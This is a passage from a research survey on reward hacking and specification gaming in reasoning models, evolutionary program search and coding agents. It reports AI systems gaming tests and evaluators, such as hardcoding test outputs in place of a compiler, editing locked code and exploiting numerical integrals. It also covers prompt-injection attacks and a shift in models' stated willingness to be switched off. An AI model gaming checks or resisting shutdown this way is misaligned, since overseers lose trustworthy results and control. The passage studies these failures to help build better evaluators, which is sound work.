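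The agent also took more steps at high effort, which gave it more chances to come across the fix. On tasks it solved at every effort level, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. If every call had the same chance of leading to the fix, the extra calls would raise the rate from 15.9 per cent to only about 28 per cent. This estimate is rough because the call counts cover only some of the tasks, but it suggests that the model also became more inclined to look for an existing answer. Each task ran only once at each effort level, but noise could hardly explain a gap of 59 percentage points.

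Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that effort had a much weaker effect in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a program can pass all its tests only by returning the wrong answer that a faulty test expects.

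They compared low and high effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six models exploited the settings more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also exploited at least one setting less often at high effort. In the sales setting, the Claude models cheated less at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall rates of exploitation with no reasoning.

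The two studies may differ because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made most of their exploits easy to carry out. Longer reasoning could change whether a model chose an exploit, but would make less difference to whether it found one. The agent in SWE-Bench Pro, however, had to search for the fix. The studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

More reasoning effort can also lead agents to search more widely while staying within the task they were set. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve a machine-learning procedure. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself, rather than settings such as budgets and logging, rose from 8 per cent at the lowest effort level to 64 per cent at the highest. The benchmark was meant to encourage such changes. In the group of runs that included the lowest level, the median number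 of evaluations rose from 4 to 16 as effort increased.

### Resisting attacks

Longer reasoning can help a model keep to its instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage of text. The attacker filled the passage with examples in which the answer was always 42. For an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Other attacks, hidden in web pages, told the model to output the word "COMPROMISED", and longer reasoning defeated most of these too. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

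Some attacks first succeeded more often as the model reasoned for longer, then failed as it reasoned for longer still. In one attack, the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven. With very little reasoning, the model could not follow the malicious instruction. A little more reasoning let it do so, and further reasoning let it recognise that it should not.

Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

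| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. Levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts, and prompts from other levels worked about equally often on all three.

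Extra reasoning did little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by rewriting a harmful request to hide its purpose. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, since answering the rewritten request might not have broken those rules. But the result also shows a limit of the method, because extra reasoning cannot give a model a clear rule that its developers never supplied.

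Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found similar gains in robustness in smaller open models, but extra reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks fairly well.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

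Gema and colleagues built tasks to find out where longer reasoning fails. They gave Claude and open models reasoning budgets from zero to thousands of tokens, and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In a separate test, they let each model choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer answers to the same question.

In the simplest task, models had to count the fruits someone had, an apple and an orange, but the question also included irrelevant statistics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distraction was snippets of computer code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy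 fell to about 80 per cent, while o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were less predictive. Showing the model real students with their grades largely corrected this. Similarly, more computation magnified the errors of the planners that used faulty world models until they could compare their predictions with real outcomes.

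Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause trouble, but accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that, on ordinary benchmarks, reasoning beyond moderate effort brought sharply diminishing returns and sometimes reduced accuracy. These failures are not reward hacking in themselves, because no proxy score rose as the answers got worse.

The safety results were mostly flat or noisy. The clearest change was on questions about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3 and stayed at around 71 or 72 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4's answers also often included the question of whether its preference was real or simulated. These are answers to a questionnaire and do not show that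 the model would act to avoid being switched off.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a reasoning model were one optimiser with a stable but wrong objective, its failures should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how often this happens. They asked models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

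error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. They call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the correct answer is 100:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
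|---|---|---|---|
| Always 103 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 97 or 103, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 102 or 104, equally often | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 or 106, equally often | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the same formula for probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, generally with at least 30 answers to each question.

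Errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers still had more inconsistent errors, although accuracy was about the same. But when they raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and errors became slightly less inconsistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

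Only the last of these tests deliberately changed the amount of reasoning, so it best shows the effect of more search. When the amount is not controlled, an answer may be long because the model is already struggling. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found that asking for more reasoning generally made attacks fail. But at every level of requested reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5 per cent of responses than in those of median length.

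Averaging several answers also made the errors more consistent, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this, since it usually cannot undo an action and try again. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest.

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser started at a random point x and moved step by step towards the minimum of

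f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is b. Each transformer learned to predict the next step, then ran on its own predictions from new starting points. Its errors became more inconsistent as the run went on, though small models eventually stalled and levelled off. Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, but they reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

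Hubinger and colleagues worry about a learned optimiser that is competent but has the wrong objective. In this experiment, competence was harder to learn than the objective. But every training example came from an optimiser with the same simple, correct objective, so the result does not show how a network would behave if its training left the objective unclear.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that this makes reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. They believe the scoring of their tasks had no serious flaws, and they expect consistent errors to dominate where the training objective is badly wrong. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of longer search when the score can be exploited.

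Critics have objected to the measure itself. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. In the last two rows of the table, error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 but the consistent error stays at 9, so the model is no less biased. A rock would also count as perfectly coherent, because its behaviour never varies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that grouping questions by reasoning length is not enough to establish the conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The objection about size seems to rule out treating higher error-incoherence as lower risk. The objection about grouping applies less to the comparison of answers to the same question.

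The wider evidence does not fit a single stable objective very well either. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to find answers online even though the corrected environment blocked it, as if it were persistently pursuing a passing result. But the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested became more inclined to cheat in some settings and less in others, and changing the wording of the dilemmas could reverse a decision. A reasoning model seems able to carry out a search using a criterion that depends partly on the task and the prompt.

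### Why comparisons between models are harder to interpret

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training increased the rate of exploitation in all four, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. One comparison was between DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model trained from it.

The later models searched for longer, but they had also been trained with rewards for solving mathematics and coding problems, and that training may also have rewarded some exploits. It made them more capable too, whereas some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which suggests that the content of the training mattered. To separate the effect of training from that of search, researchers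 would need to vary the amount of reasoning both before and after training.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and finds that stronger models generally cheat more. This result has the same limitation, because stronger models may search better but also differ in training, knowledge and skill with tools.

In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, some reasoning models that were told to win a chess game tampered with it. This is a plain example of an out-of-scope solution, because the designers wanted a win by legal moves. But a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones in such a test could come from their training as easily as from longer search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that the experiment covers a single toy setting.

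### Finding routes and applying limits

A model can use extra reasoning to find more ways of reaching a goal, or to recall and apply the limits on how it may reach that goal. In a hypothetical case, an agent that reasons briefly finds an exploit on 20 per cent of tasks and uses 80 per cent of the exploits it finds, so it cheats on 16 per cent of tasks. If longer reasoning lets it find an exploit on 90 per cent of tasks and changes nothing else, it cheats on 72 per cent. But if the longer reasoning also leads it to use only 15 per cent of the exploits it finds, it cheats on 13.5 per cent. The same increase in search could therefore greatly raise the risk or slightly reduce it.

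According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can keep to a limit only if it separates trusted instructions from other text, the limit exists, and the model knows the limit and applies it to the case at hand. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the limit. This explains why the gains were largest in tasks with explicit, unambiguous rules. An agent that finds an official fix in a repository's history may instead have to work out that the designers did not want it to look there.

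When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, the rate of exploitation fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding ones. Developers would rarely be able to name every exploit in advance. Giving models an honest alternative sometimes worked too. In a data-entry task with a missing file, telling the models to skip anything they could not do brought the rate of fabricated answers below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 per cent.

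A model may also recall a limit on its behaviour without obeying it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes cheat even after their written reasoning mentions an instruction not to.

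## Automated program search in mathematics and engineering

Raising a reasoning model's effort lengthens one attempt at a problem. An evolutionary program search makes thousands of attempts and builds new ones on the best so far. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this in a loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that gives any program a numerical score.
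2. A language model reads some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The highest scorers join the population that supplies the next round of parents.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it write programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a tight packing of hexagons, rather than programs that construct one directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. One call to the language model could therefore produce a program that examined millions of objects. New programs started from the best object found so far.

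More computing power and a better language model both make the search stronger. On one test problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published result much sooner than runs with two, but they made more calls to the language model in total. A cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but still beat the published result at the lowest cost, a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. These comparisons measured how fast scores improved, not how often a high score was false.

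### How one false score spreads

In an evolutionary search, a program that exploits the evaluator becomes a parent, and its offspring can inherit the exploit, whereas best-of-n has to find every exploit by chance.

Suppose one program in a hundred contains an exploit that outscores everything else. Each place in the next generation goes to a copy of the better of two programs picked at random, and the language model's edits never remove the exploit. After t rounds, the expected share of programs with the exploit is

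1 − 0.99^(2^t).

| Rounds | Share of programs with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 9 | 99.4% |

After t rounds of selection, the chance of getting an exploit is the same as with best-of-n when n is 2^t, so nine rounds are equivalent to 512 independent draws. Real systems often slow the spread of exploits by dividing the population into "islands" that only occasionally exchange programs, or by keeping the best program of each of several kinds. Neither measure helps the user much if the system reports the program with the highest score overall.

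A false score can also spread because programs start from the best object so far. If the evaluator overrates an object enough to set a false record, even programs without an exploit will start from it. Those programs will get no credit for beating the previous record, because the false one is higher.

### Exploits of mathematical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked a condition only at a finite number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

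The clearest case was the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its size. For a non-negative f, the score is the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

over all shifts t from 0 to 1. Earlier mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked. According to Georgiev and colleagues, it always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score.

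They do not describe the functions in detail, but such an exploit could work as follows. Suppose the evaluator measures a function's height at a thousand points, and the function is tall only between them. If the evaluator finds only a tenth of the true area, the bottom of the fraction is a hundred times too small. An accurate estimate of the top would then make the score a hundred times too high.

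Georgiev and colleagues did not repair this evaluator and run the search again. They say they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, as they did for several related problems. A computer can calculate the integrals of these functions exactly from the heights of the steps, so no error can come from a function's behaviour between sample points. On one related problem, where lower is better, step functions improved the best known bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

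The search "always eventually" cheated, which suggests that running it for longer made an exploit more likely. But this was an early experiment with a design that the team soon abandoned, and the team did not report the number of runs or how long each took to cheat.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of exploit. The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One reported that the system had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Other programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled.

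AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but it was able to influence the evaluation without doing so. In Python, the language of these programs, an object can include its own code for reporting its length, so an evaluator that checks the length of such an object runs code that the candidate wrote. Forbidding changes to the evaluator is therefore not enough to keep it independent. A safer evaluator would accept only plain numbers or text and do all the counting itself.

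### A compression program that compressed nothing

An engineering study gives the best before-and-after figures. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores information about every token in a *key-value cache*, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens to drop from the cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy by a language model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tests after the policy had compressed the model's cache.

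In two of four runs of 500 iterations each, the best policy scored 95.6 while supposedly dropping 88 per cent of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with nothing dropped. The researchers found the scores suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the two policies had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

The original program sorted the tokens so that the most important ones came last, then took only as many from the end as the memory budget allowed. In both runs, the language model had removed the second step, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator never counted the tokens. Poudel and colleagues restored the step and retested the policies.

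| Policy, with 88% of the cache to be dropped | Reported score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy from the first affected run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Best policy from the second affected run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| Best existing method in the same comparison | 70.6 | – |
| The researchers' final policy | 84.6 | – |

The same false score hid a difference of 41 points. Once a program keeps every token, its rule for ranking them has no effect on its score, so the exploit both inflated scores and stopped selection from favouring better rules.

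A policy that really dropped most of the cache was also unlikely to catch up with one that kept everything. The runs began with a weak set of ranking rules, and an earlier 500-iteration search from the same starting point reached only 73.4, even though it had to drop slightly less of the cache.

For a later run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers tried to protect the selection step by putting it outside the part of the program marked as editable. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a good ranking rule. The program using it scored 90.7 with 83 per cent of the cache dropped, close to the 91.2 the researchers report for their own best policy. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the best. The new program had removed the selection step, as before, but this time from code that was meant to be locked.

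Only comments in the file marked which part the language model was allowed to edit. The default prompt did not tell the model about these markers, and the software that applied its edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the permitted part had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five. When the researchers discovered the exploit, they discarded the final result and reported the program from iteration 1,073.

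Stopping this run at iteration 1,073 would have given the user a sound program, much as best-of-n can give better answers with fewer samples. But this was the only one of three planned runs that finished, and shorter runs had already found the same exploit. The iteration at which the exploit appeared in this run therefore does not show how long a search can safely run.

Poudel and colleagues attribute the loss of the good program to an edit outside the permitted part, not to selection against its ranking rule. The edit explains how the exploit arose, but the exploit ranked first because the evaluator scored it higher. A working lock or a check on the number of tokens would have prevented this particular outcome.

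The new evaluator includes such a check. For policies that choose individual tokens, it rejects an output as invalid, rather than giving it a low score, if the output has the wrong number of tokens, duplicates, or positions outside the prompt. The rule is looser for policies that keep or drop whole blocks, because the code that selects the blocks determines how many tokens remain. The stated conditions alone would let such a policy keep every block, so the selection code still needs to be locked. The researchers propose a way to do this in about ten lines of code.

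The researchers got their final policy mainly by redesigning the starting program, after earlier searches had stalled or produced policies that failed at high compression. The redesigned program scored about 91.2 before the search began, and 25 iterations added only about 0.2. From a very different starting program, 500 iterations produced nothing that scored above 6.2 on the first-stage test. The better starting point strengthened the search far more than extra iterations did, and it also left less room for an exploit to raise the score.

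### Testing the winner on different data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and searched for versions that reduced a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. One of the resulting designs outperformed the baseline probes, with a probability above 95 per cent, estimated by resampling the data.

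The error rate on the validation set could be misleading because the set contained only short prompts. The researchers found that existing probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a search scored only on short prompts could select a design with the same weakness. They therefore compared the finished probes on separate test prompts, including long documents, multi-turn conversations, and attempts to disguise an attack.

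A new test set can expose a program that only fits the data used to select it, but not a fault that the old and new tests share. If the cache researchers had used new prompts without counting the tokens, the policies that kept everything would have done well again. Fixed test sets also don't show how a program performs against an opponent who adapts. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who could adjust their prompts to the probe.

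### What an exact check rules out

Some mathematical results are easy to check exactly once someone has found them. In one of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues looked for finite sets of whole numbers that have many different differences and few different sums. A set U that contains zero and no negative numbers gives a lower bound on a constant that mathematicians want to know:

1 + log(D/S) / log(2m + 1),

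where D is the number of different differences between members of U, S is the number of different sums and m is the largest member. The formula requires D to be at most 2m + 1.

For U = {0, 1, 3}, the differences are the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The bound is therefore 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. Anyone can repeat the count, and a set that gives a higher bound is an improvement even if it looks strange.

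The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that raised it to 1.1479, and a longer run found a set of 54,265 numbers that raised it to 1.1584. Here more search improved the real result as well as the score. Mathematicians later reached 1.173 by methods closer to those used before AlphaEvolve, so even with an exact evaluator, the search had not found the best answer.

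A candidate program could make even this exact count wrong by redefining how a list's length is computed. The user can guard against that by saving the set as plain numbers and counting them again with a separate program.

Exact checking can be slow or restrict the search. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator that could make rounding errors and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a problem about how many points can lie on how many lines, ordinary computer arithmetic cannot reliably determine whether a point is exactly on a line, so they limited the search to points with whole-number coordinates, which excludes some valid arrangements. When they looked for cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie within a fixed cube, because the search could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

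A *proof checker* extends exact checking to statements about infinitely many cases. Programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results already established. Georgiev and colleagues used Lean in work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In the version they studied, space is a finite grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and the lines wrap around the edges. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional set with at most

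p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

Testing the construction on many primes could not show that it works for all of them. The researchers therefore used Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, to derive formulas for the sizes of the constructed sets, and compared the formulas with actual counts. In one case, they used AlphaProof to turn the argument into a proof that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the argument involved more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

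If the checker works, this process rules out false steps in the proof, but it cannot show that the theorem is the one people wanted.

### Correct calculations for the wrong problem

Georgiev and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in a problem about networks of points in which some pairs are joined. The question is how few triangles a large network can have if a given share of the possible pairs are joined. Mathematicians already knew the answer for every share, so the problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

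AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of possible triangles against its share of joined pairs. It then connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. The researchers soon noticed that AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the known best curve, which should have been impossible.

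The plotted networks were all genuine, but the lines drawn between them were wrong. If half of the pairs are joined, a network can have no triangles. If two-thirds are joined, at least 22.2 per cent of the possible triangles must be present. A straight line between these two points gives 13.3 per cent when 60 per cent of pairs are joined, but the true minimum is about 14.2 per cent. The real curve bulges above the line, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

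A proof checker would not have prevented this, because the researchers had asked for the wrong area. The evaluator had calculated the area under the lines correctly, and a proof checker could have confirmed that.

They repaired the score with two facts about the true minimum. It never falls as more pairs are joined, and it never rises more than three times as fast as the share of joined pairs. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum everywhere else on the graph. With only the two networks above, the limit at 60 per cent would be 22.2 per cent, which is above the true minimum but not impossible. Adding suitable networks in between lowers the limit towards the true minimum but never below it. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

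The new score was still an approximation, but it erred only by underrating results. A stronger search could bring the score closer to the true value but could not make a result look better than it was. For other problems, an evaluator that errs in only one direction may be easier to build than an exact one.

Another mismatch arises when a question concerns arbitrarily large cases but the evaluator can test only finite ones. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of numbers that have both few sums and few products when the arithmetic wraps around at a prime. For primes near a billion, its sets slightly beat the best known general construction, and the counts were correct. The mathematicians studied the method and concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible as the sets grew. A user who reported only the score might have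 wrongly claimed a theoretical advance.

An unexpected score may also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which values of two constants made an inequality true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all other values. It ruled out fewer than they expected. For polynomials of degree five, they expected one constant to have a minimum of 0.6 when the other was zero, but the search indicated a minimum of about 0.54. They had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities the search had suggested.

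### Detecting exploits

The researchers caught most of these exploits because they knew how good a legitimate score could be. They had a proven maximum for the overlap problem, the known curve for the triangle problem, and the uncompressed model's accuracy for the cache. An unsolved problem often has no such limit close to the best known result, so a false score that beats the record by a small margin looks like a discovery.

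Stronger search can make a fault easier to notice by pushing a false score to an impossible level, but an exploit that adds only a little to a legitimate result may go unnoticed for much longer. Users therefore need to inspect what a program produced as well as its score, as the cache researchers did when they looked at which tokens remained.

The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied is designed to catch faults earlier. Before a run starts, a *critique agent*, a language model with instructions about known kinds of reward hacking, examines the problem description and the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues judge it effective at identifying common hacks. Users can also test the evaluator briefly and look at pictures of the results.

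That judgement comes from interviews and observation, not from a comparison of runs with and without the agent. Hacks remained common once the searches were under way, and one mathematician said that a run that seemed to be going well was often cheating. Participants therefore started with short runs, watched what happened, and corrected the set-up before committing to a run of several days.

A critic that reads the evaluator in advance can recognise familiar faults, but it cannot examine programs the search has not yet written. A detector that examines every new program could catch more. But if it missed one exploit in ten, the search would need only about ten times as many programs to be as likely to produce an undetected exploit as it would be without the detector, and selection would then favour whatever the detector had missed. Checks such as counting tokens are more dependable because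 they enforce a requirement directly instead of trying to recognise cheating, but they work only for requirements that someone has thought to write down.

Evaluators that give partial credit need particular care. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes found that a score rewarding near misses guided the search better than one accepting only complete solutions. In Bäuerle and colleagues' study, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The mathematician discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but pointed out that solutions for 99 per cent of them might look very different from solutions for all of them. The developers suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without settling on one. A separate yes-or-no check of the final result would also prevent the user from mistaking a near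 miss for a solution.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

The cases show that program searches can find and spread exploits, but not how often they do. The surprising cases that Dharna and colleagues collected in *AI Finds A Way* have the same limitation, and they also leave out any exploit that nobody noticed.

Two of the four short cache runs ended in an exploit. All four started from the same program and used an evaluator with the same fault, so the 50 per cent rate mostly shows how easy that one fault was to find. Georgiev and colleagues report on every problem they tried, including the failures, which avoids one source of bias. But they count problems, and each may have taken many runs and several versions of the evaluator.

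The 2,300 experiments run by Bäuerle and colleagues' participants are a more promising basis for an estimate. Researchers could sample them at random, including runs with ordinary scores, and have specialists check the best programs with independent evaluators. To find out whether stronger search raises the rate, they would also need to keep the evaluators the same, vary the number of iterations and the language model, and count the exploits and genuine improvements each time.

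## Coding agents run inside a search loop

Coding agents write a program, run tests on it and revise it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) kept the tests the same while such agents continued their search, and measured how far each program's test results overstated its quality. They all work at Weco AI, which developed AIDE, one of the three search strategies in the study.

### Visible and held-out tests

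SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, which range in size from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of *visible tests* that it can run as often as it likes. The researchers keep a second set, the *held-out tests*, to evaluate the result. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

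The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in a single query. The specification says that such combinations must work, and the reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure reward hacking by

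gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The visible pass rate is the proxy score, and the held-out pass rate stands in for the true objective.

The coding agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran with several models. The researchers ran each agent inside an outer loop that chose which version of the program to work on next.

| Strategy | How it continues the search | What it returns |
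|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Branches from promising versions, with new drafts, repairs or improvements | Version with the highest visible score |
| Linear | Revises the latest version | Latest version |
| Autoresearch | Revises along a single chain | Version with the highest visible score |

### A lookup table in place of a compiler

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. In a run that combined Codex with AIDE, an early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones.

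Codex later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it over the earlier, real compiler.

Codex made the discovery when it wrote the table, and AIDE selected the table when it compared 97 with 53. Running the search for longer gave Codex more chances to write such a table, but under AIDE's selection rule, one was enough. AIDE also branches from high-scoring versions, so later versions could build on the table, much as an exploit spreads in an evolutionary program search.

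If AIDE had made its final choice using a few dozen test programs that Codex had never seen, it would almost certainly have chosen the real compiler over the table. Linear would have returned the last version, so its result would have depended on when Codex wrote the table.

### What happens as the search continues

For each step of the search, Zhao and colleagues report the average gap over the middle half of the runs, which describes a typical run, and the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of the runs exceed.

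The typical gap did not close for any agent. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, but these clearly grew in later steps. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew. Among the strategies, AIDE and Linear had larger typical gaps after a longer search, while the gap under Autoresearch stayed flatter. More search therefore did not reliably turn brittle early programs into sound ones.

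However, the gap can grow while the programs improve. Suppose a program's visible pass rate rises from 40 to 100 per cent and its held-out pass rate from 30 to 70. The gap triples, from 10 points to 30, but the program is much better. Zhao and colleagues plot the gap at each step, not the held-out pass rate, so their curves cannot show a turnover point.

The choice of strategy had no consistent effect on the gap. With Claude Code, all three strategies ended with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest under AIDE. Linear returns the latest version whatever its score, so it should have had much smaller gaps if the main cause were the outer loop selecting high-scoring versions. In most runs, that selection seems to have mattered less than it did in the compiler run. Under every strategy, the agents were already revising their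 code to pass the visible tests.

In an earlier study by the same team, which appears as an appendix to SpecBench, agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The proxy was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the true objective was the speed of training a whole network that used it. After 10 search steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

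Some of the difference may come from real exploits, such as switching off calculations that the kernel needs only in training. But the study counts a kernel as hacked whenever it runs faster alone but does not speed up training. If a kernel takes 1 per cent of the training time, legitimately doubling its speed saves only half a per cent, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

The team also had the agents review their own search for signs of hacking whenever the score improved. This lowered the hacking rate from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the kernel tasks, but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a set of programming-contest problems.

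### A more efficient search that hacked less

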